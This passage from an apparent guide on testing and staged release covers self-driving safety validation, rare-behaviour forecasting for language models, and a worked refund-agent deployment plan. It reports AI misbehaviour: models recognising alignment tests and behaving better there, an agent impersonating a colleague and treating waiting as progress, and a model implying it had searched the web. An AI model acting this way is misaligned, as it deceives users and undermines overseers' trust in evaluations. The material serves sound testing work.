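Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure gets the best score. Suppose three mild disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, together make the car drive into the water. Their combined probability is 1 in 1,000, which scores −6.9. A single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000 causes the same failure and scores −9.2. The search ranks the first path higher, and engineers should fix that one first.

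The search returns one path to failure and the probability of that path. The total failure rate may be much higher, because many less likely paths can add up to a greater probability than that one. The search can also return crashes that no driver could avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian who jumps in front of the car, unless the tester excludes them from the definition of failure. If the search finds no failures, it may have stopped too early.

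### Faster tests, from 2023 to 2026

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained the simulated cars around the tested car to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at a critical moment. Such training is slow because almost every second of driving is uneventful, and the simulated cars learn nothing about crashes from it. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and linked the remaining ones. With the importance weights, the tests still estimated the crash rate in ordinary traffic, using 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving.

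They also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual ones. This tested how the real car steered and braked, but it was a poor test of whether its sensors would have detected real cars around it, because the virtual cars existed only as data.

Some of the same researchers then used the approach to develop a test similar to a driving exam. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of 14 basic scenarios. In a second test with simulated traffic, it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The difference is so large that considerable error in the simulator wouldn't change the conclusion, but assessing a much safer system would require a more accurate simulator.

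Newer simulators generate the scenery as well as the traffic. In February 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, which produces artificial camera and laser-sensor data for scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered. One example was a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, a real Waymo car drove into floodwater. To turn a generated flood into a test, someone still has to put the simulated car on a 40 mph road, decide that it must stop, and check that it does.

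### Can the simulator be trusted?

A simulator can be wrong about the physics, what the sensors would detect, or how other people would react. Generated scenes add another source of error, because a model that learned mostly from ordinary driving has to extrapolate to produce a flood. The resulting scene may look convincing to a person but still give the wrong laser reflections.

Running more simulated trips makes the estimate more precise but cannot correct such an error. In the importance sampling example, the simulated car drove into 20% of floods. If real water is harder to recognise and a real car would drive into 60%, the true failure rate is three times the estimate.

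A few physical tests can reveal a gap that large. If the testers repeat 12 of the flood scenarios on a track, they should expect about seven failures. If the simulator's 20% failure rate were correct, the chance of seven or more would be less than 1%. The testers can also recreate past incidents in the simulator. A simulator that can't reproduce the April flood failure with the April software is no use for testing the fix. Agreement in 12 scenarios or a few incidents is still little evidence of the simulator's accuracy in other kinds of scenarios, so the comparison has to cover each condition for which the testers rely on simulation.

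### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

Older safety standards for cars mainly deal with parts that break. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm caused when nothing has broken, either because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. A typical case would be a car that detects floodwater and drives into it.

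The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Makers must look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, improve the system or restrict its use, and test the known hazardous scenarios. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long drives and randomised simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The search continues after release, since customers will encounter some scenarios before the maker does.

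The safety standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Its main author was Phil Koopman, a self-driving specialist. The maker has to consider long lists of hazards and pitfalls and get an independent assessment, but the standard doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a maximum crash rate.

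The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the claim is that cars stay out of closed lanes, every entry into one counts against the claim, even when nobody is hurt. With such an indicator, the six incidents in Phoenix would have been strong evidence against the safety case, although they barely affected the crash statistics.

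Neither standard can define how much searching for hazards is enough, so both leave that judgement, the hardest one, to the maker. A company can also end up treating a long list of hazards as a form to fill in. The standards' main value may be that they force a company to write down its assumptions, such as that a weather alert will arrive before the flood, so that outsiders can challenge them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

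Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because developers test thousands of prompts and users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast the rare behaviors that may appear among those billions.

A model's replies vary, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer today may get a dangerous one tomorrow. The method estimates each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour is a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word, even if the text would appear only once in a million replies. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities to measure how the maximum grows with the number of prompts. According to a result in extreme value statistics, that maximum,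 suitably transformed, tends to grow along a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger numbers of prompts.

The numbers below are invented but follow the method's formula. Only the first three rows come from testing.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a billion |
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
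| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

A developer who collected one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, prompts from a million users would probably include one that often produces the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts depend on test prompts that resemble real ones, and an attacker who looks for bad prompts will find them sooner than they would turn up by chance. Someone must also describe the behaviour in advance, so the method can't find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

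### Replaying real work

Developers can get realistic prompts by reusing real ones. In 2025 OpenAI researchers took ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying details, deleted the last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. They found, without looking for it, that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for something.

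Agents are harder to replay because the tester has recorded results only for the commands in the original run. Once an agent chooses a different command, the tester needs a working copy of the files, databases and services as they were at the time. Old tasks are also a sample of the old operational profile, and people will probably give a more capable agent longer tasks.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

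Task length is also a condition to test. If an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task, and it repairs none of these mistakes, it completes 98% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A second agent that makes mistakes at the same rate but notices and repairs half of them completes 61% of the 1,000-step tasks. Tests on 20-step tasks would hardly distinguish the two agents, because their success rates would be about 98% and 99%.

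In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how such mistakes developed in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent AI systems. Typically, the original error entered after 18% of the run and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

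In one reported run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent acted as if it had asked the right person and treated each step as progress.

An AI model annotated the 95 runs, one instance per run, and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them. Humans had also labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these the model placed the origin earlier than the human label. The two definitions allow this, since an early error may become decisive only later. The study includes no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and succeed anyway. The runs came from public collections of older systems, and current agents may recover more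 often.

The findings still suggest that a tester could plant a false belief early in a long task, such as a wrong delivery date in the agent's notes, and let later messages contradict it, rather than wait for an error to occur by chance. The tester then checks whether the agent notices and whether it undoes what it did in the meantime. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

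Testers also need to check the final answer against the record of the run. In one system, 26 of 58 runs ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written. A tester who saw only the answer would have blamed the model's reasoning.

### When a model suspects a test

A gateway server behaves the same whether or not somebody is testing it, but a language model can look for signs of a test, such as an implausible company or a temptation that seems too convenient. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases in one evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

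This makes test results a weaker guide to how the model will behave in use. Normally, by the 3/p rule, 1,000 test runs without a dangerous action would rule out a rate above about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 40 clean runs rule out only a rate above about 7%. Even 7% may be too low, because whatever kept the model from suspecting a test in those 40 runs, such as an unusually simple task, may also have affected its behaviour.

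The calculation describes the worst case. A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, and a model with good intentions would act the same either way. A model may also suspect a test during real work. If it does so as often as it does in tests, and behaves the same in both settings, the tests remain representative. Developers therefore need to measure how often models suspect a test in real use as well as in tests.

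Researchers can also test whether a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some evaluations, so its good results had depended partly on that recognition. This gives better evidence than asking the model, but the suppression may also affect its behaviour in other ways.

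Replayed work helps because it lacks the marks of an invented scenario, although a copied database with no recent entries could still reveal the test. Developers should be careful about training a model until it stops mentioning tests, because it may still recognise them. The reported rate of suspicion would then fall, but the tests would be no more informative. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of realism, but it can detect a dangerous action only when the model attempts one.

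## A test and release plan for one system, worked through

The refund shop's tests will miss some of the language model's faults, so the shop's plan also has to limit the damage those faults can do. Six cyber security agencies from five countries similarly tell organisations to assume that AI agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026, quoted in TinyFish, 2026).

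The agencies also recommend considering simpler tools for repetitive tasks, since these tools may be less risky than an agent. Checking the shop's three limits needs no AI, so the language model only reads messages, finds the order and proposes a refund. A short program of ordinary code, the checker, then compares the proposal with the limits, and only the checker can order a payment. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, with a fallback for when the checker rejects a proposal. In the shop, rejected proposals go to the staff.

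If the model approves a $600 payment in response to a sad story, the checker stops it. But the checker can't detect that the model has refunded the wrong shirt. The plan therefore treats a forbidden payment, which breaks one of the three limits, differently from a misreading that stays within them.

Staff currently decide all 100 of the shop's daily requests. The owner expects the agent to pay 80 of them, at an average of $50 each, and a smaller staff to decide the other 20.

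### One row for each limit

| Limit | Assumption | Test | Pass criterion | Who signs | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The $500 limit covers the whole order, in dollars | $499.99, $500.00, $500.01, 480 euros | Pays the first two, hands over the others | Head of finance | The limit, a currency or the checker changes |
| Date | Days run from delivery, in the customer's time zone | Days 30 and 31, including across 29 February and New Year | Pays on day 30, hands over on day 31 | Customer service manager | The shop sells in a new time zone, or the checker changes |
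| Refund history | The database lists each refund once | Third and fourth refunds; a database that lists every refund twice | Pays the third, hands over the fourth, ignores copies | Head of finance | The database or its permissions change |
| Peak load with reduced capacity | At most 60 requests an hour | Up to 120 an hour with half the servers off, on every server type, then back to normal | No request lost; recovers without a restart | Operations engineer | A new server type, or an hour with more than 60 requests |
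| Uptime | The agent restarts every week | Six weeks of test requests without a restart | Memory use and response times stay level | Operations engineer | A longer pause between releases |
| Duplicate replies from the payment provider | Each payment produces one reply | Repeat some replies and lose others | Both companies' records match to the cent | Head of finance | The provider changes its interface |
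| Provider's deadline | No refund stays open for 48 hours | Leave a test refund undecided | An alarm at 24 hours reaches someone who can act | Customer service manager | The provider's contract changes |
| Unusual customer messages | No message can change the rule | 500 messages: blank, very long, in other languages, about several orders, or posing as instructions from the shop | No forbidden payment; at least 490 read correctly or handed over | Customer service manager | The model, its instructions or the message form changes |
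| Reviewers' capacity | Staff get 20 cases a day and can decide 30 | One day with 60 cases, with temporary help on call | Every case decided within 24 hours | Customer service manager | Someone leaves, or handovers exceed 25 a day for a week |
| Reviewers' attention | Staff notice 80% of wrong proposals | 50 planted errors in a week | At least 40 caught | Owner | Every three months |

Each person who signs would have to deal with the loss if the assumption were wrong, and none of them is responsible for meeting the release date. Under the last column, a passed test no longer counts once the system has changed. The column also covers changes outside the agent, such as an employee leaving.

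The table includes the blank message because of an outage at Cloudflare. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task, which was part of a programme to make changes safer. The task was supposed to delete only the blocks of internet addresses that customers wanted removed. Its query left one value blank, so the server returned every block, and the task began deleting them all. Engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take, but had not tested a task that ran by itself.

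### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent and staff decide the same real requests. Staff don't see the agent's answers, and only the staff's decisions take effect.

When the agent and staff disagree, someone has to determine who was right. Salako and Muhammad recommend deciding in advance what counts as a correct answer and applying that rule independently of the system's output. This is hard for cars, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. A refund decision is easier to judge afterwards from the order. A second employee should also decide 300 of the requests on which the agent and staff agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

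The shop runs the agent this way for 30 days, or 3,000 decisions. The agent passes if it approves no forbidden payments and makes at most 20 misreadings. That limit is low enough to show with 95% confidence that the misreading rate is below 1%. No money moves, so the trial can't test for double payments. It also can't show whether customers will learn which wording gets a refund approved.

### Confidence bootstrapping

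*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) presents a method for questions such as how much the shop can let the agent do after 3,000 clean decisions. The method calculates how likely a new system is to get through a limited further period without a mishap, rather than trying to show that it will be safe for its whole life. If the system gets through that period, the longer record justifies a longer next period.

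The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate q per use. After n clean uses, the probability of m more is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ)

This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, so it uses whichever q makes the result lowest. That is a middling value, because a very faulty system would probably have failed already and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next stage too. The result depends only on P and on the length of the next stage relative to the clean record. For 95% confidence in the next stage, Bishop and colleagues calculate these values:

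| Length of the next stage, as a multiple of the clean record | Starting probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row the record contributes almost nothing, and the assessor has to be about 95% sure from the start.

Suppose the tests and a second programmer's review justify 82% confidence that the checker can never allow a forbidden payment. The next stage can then be as long as the whole record so far. For a next stage of 3,000 decisions, the worst case is a fault that appears about once in 4,000 decisions. A checker with that fault has a 47% chance of getting through 3,000 decisions, so the confidence is

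(0.82 + 0.18 × 0.47²) / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

The 95% applies to each stage separately. At the start, the chance that the agent will ever make a forbidden payment could still be as high as 18%.

Like any clean record, this one counts only while the system and the mix of requests stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, that a summer's driving is not a suitable sample for winter. One mishap removes all confidence, because it disproves the claim that the system has no such fault. They consider that claim plausible only for very simple systems, so the shop applies it to the checker and not to the language model. Replacing the language model would change the proposals sent to the checker, so the shop would have to repeat the shadow month.

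The starting probability is the weakest part. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) itself points out that any assessment made before operation may be wrong, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

Safe Autonomy's *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) makes the more basic objection that relying on a clean test record in this way, or on phased deployment, exposes other road users to undue risk. It proposes basing confidence on the safety case instead. The shop can adopt part of this by stopping the release if any assumption in its table is broken, even if nobody has lost money.

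### Staged release and the largest possible loss

| Stage | Share of customers | Clean decisions required | Daily payment limit | Largest possible loss in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | 3,000 (30 days) | $0 | $0 |
| Small release | 10% | 300 (30 days) | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Half release | 50% | 1,500 (30 days) | $3,000 | $90,000 |
| Full release, first period | 100% | 4,800 (48 days) | $6,000 | $288,000 |

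Each stage includes no more decisions than the clean record before it. Because the limit is set in decisions, it allows fewer days as the share grows. After 3,300 clean decisions, the next stage can last up to 330 days at 10 requests a day, but only 33 days at 100.

The agent pays from a separate account. Each morning the head of finance compares the previous day's payments with the orders and only then refills the account to the daily limit. If this check works, the shop can lose at most one day's limit. The last column is calculated as if every payment were wrong and nobody noticed for the whole stage. After any forbidden payment, the agent returns to shadow running and the count restarts from zero.

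The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, also recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, because organisations can't anticipate every risk. One of its examples is an agent that needs approval for payments above a set amount.

The shop chooses customers at random so that every stage has the same mix. Large operators often start with their least critical customers instead. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company releases updates to one of its main systems to free customers first, and that automatic health checks reverse any change that causes trouble. Since its 2025 outages, the company has also released most configuration changes gradually. Starting with free customers limits the damage from a failure, but their traffic may differ from that of large customers, so a trouble-free first stage is weaker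 evidence about the next stage than it would be with random selection.

The daily limit is itself a new boundary condition. After a holiday, requests triple and proper refunds come to about $12,000 a day. With a limit of $6,000, the agent would stop around midday and send the remaining customers to staff who are already overloaded. The owner should raise the limit to $18,000 for that week, in writing, and accept the larger possible loss.

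### Conditions that no stage will meet by chance

Microsoft's *Safe deployment practices* advises widening a release as it proves itself in production. By that standard, the company's July fix proved itself for more than three months. According to the incident report that Willison quoted, Google's faulty code reached every region in 2025 without once running. A staged release tests the new version under ordinary conditions, and the early stages also reduce the load on it.

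Suppose the shop has five peak days a year and the payment provider has outages on two days a year. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 36 years, and the chance of this happening during the 90 days before full release is less than 1%. The provider is probably busy after holidays too, which makes the combination more likely than this, but still too rare to wait for.

The shop therefore schedules two tests. Before the half release, engineers replay a post-holiday day on a copy of the system with half the servers off and the provider's replies delayed. Before the full release, they switch off half the live servers for an hour on a quiet weekday morning, with staff ready to take over. They repeat both tests each autumn, before the real peak. Dates are easier to test, because testers can set the copy's clock to 31 December or 29 February.

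### Monitors and the fallback

The table of limits also defines the range the tests covered. Monitors check live conditions against this range. They track requests per hour, days since the last restart, the age of the oldest open refund, server type, and the language and length of each message. A single message outside the range goes to staff. If the whole system is outside it, an alarm goes to the operations engineer, who can switch to the fallback.

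After its February outage, Cloudflare planned an automatic stop for changes that spread too fast or too broadly. The shop could add a similar limit that stops the agent after 60 payments in an hour, since even the busiest hour after a holiday should bring only about 48.

Monitors miss any condition that nobody thought to measure, and their false alarms use up staff time. If the message monitor sends 15% of the agent's 80 ordinary requests to staff, their workload rises from 20 to 32 requests a day, which is more than they can decide.

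There are also too few staff to replace the agent on their own, so the fallback needs some automation that works without the language model. Suppose 60 of the 100 daily requests arrive on a simple form, for under $100, from customers with no earlier refund. The checker can pay these by itself. Staff get the other 40, and their backlog grows by 10 a day, so new cases reach the 48-hour wait after six days. After a holiday, when all requests triple, they reach it in only 16 hours. The shop therefore needs temporary staff it can call in on the same day. It should also run on the fallback for one day every three months to check whether the arrangement works. In a similar drill in April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff practised emergency access to their own systems.

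Cloudflare's software now uses the last good configuration when it can't read a new one. Doing the same with the shop's refund history would be dangerous, because yesterday's copy would lack any refunds made since it was saved, and the agent might pay them again. If the history is unreadable, every request should go to staff.

### Undoing changes, old ones included

In November, Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made in July. To avoid the same problem, the shop keeps an off switch for every change to the agent until that change has been through a post-holiday peak. Every three months, an engineer uses the oldest switch to turn off its change on the test copy, then reruns the tests. Switches can't stay forever, because 20 of them allow about a million combinations, most of which nobody will have tested.

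A switch also can't recover money already paid out. arc42's *Canary deployment* notes that rolling back redirects traffic at once, but that correct operation also depends on the data the new version has written. Cloudflare's engineers stopped the faulty cleanup task after 50 minutes, then needed over four more hours to restore what it had removed. The shop should be able to list every payment each version made, and should decide in advance who will contact the customers.

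### What to record

For each decision, the shop logs the software version, the full request, the conditions the monitors measure, the agent's proposal, the final outcome and the type of any mistake.

Near misses go into the same log. They include payments that the checker blocked, refunds that staff decided with fewer than 8 of the 48 hours left, and days when payments came close to the limit. Each entry records what prevented the loss and whether it would work again. Raising an alarm's threshold because the alarm keeps going off counts as a change, so the person who signed for that limit has to sign again.

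The monthly summary should report how many times the agent has encountered each boundary condition, as well as its days of operation. After 90 days, it might list six requests for exactly $500, 41 requests on day 30, one duplicate reply, no post-holiday peaks and no provider outages outside a drill. The owner could then see that the clean record doesn't cover the last two conditions, which they couldn't tell from a count of days without an incident.

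### Cost, and which limits to test first

If the agent saves $2 in wages on each of the 80 requests it pays, full operation saves $160 a day, or about $58,000 a year. The three stages before full release delay $11,520 of the first year's saving, roughly a fifth. Cutting the small release from 30 days to 10 would recover almost $2,900, but the shop would then have about 80 real payments to examine instead of 240. If it found no double payments, by the 3/p rule it could rule out only a double-payment rate above about 4%, instead of about 1%.

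Tests on and beside the written limits cost almost nothing once someone has automated them, so the shop runs them all. For the expensive ones, it can compare the cost with a rough expected loss:

expected yearly loss = chance of meeting the limit × chance of failing there × loss from the failure

All the figures below are guesses of the kind an owner would have to make.

| Limit | Chance of meeting it in a year | Chance of failing there | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of the test |
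|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of exactly $500 | 100% | 5% | $200 | $10 | $5 |
| Duplicate replies | 50% | 20% | $4,000 | $400 | $300 |
| Peak with half the servers off | 20% | 50% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Provider closed for a week | 1% | 90% | $50,000 | $450 | $3,000 |

Based on these figures, the shop tests the first three. For the last, it writes a procedure and gets a quote from a second provider, which costs less than a full rehearsal.

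The least reliable part of the estimate is the chance of meeting a rare limit, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the provider is ten times as likely to close for a week, the expected loss is $4,500 and the rehearsal is worth paying for. If a loss would put the shop out of business, the owner shouldn't rely on the estimate, and should cap the loss or run the test however unlikely the event seems. Among the remaining limits, the owner should spend first on testing those that ordinary use won't reveal cheaply. Shadow running will probably reveal a mistake on day 31 without harming anyone, but a fault that needs a holiday peak will first appear when 300 customers are waiting.
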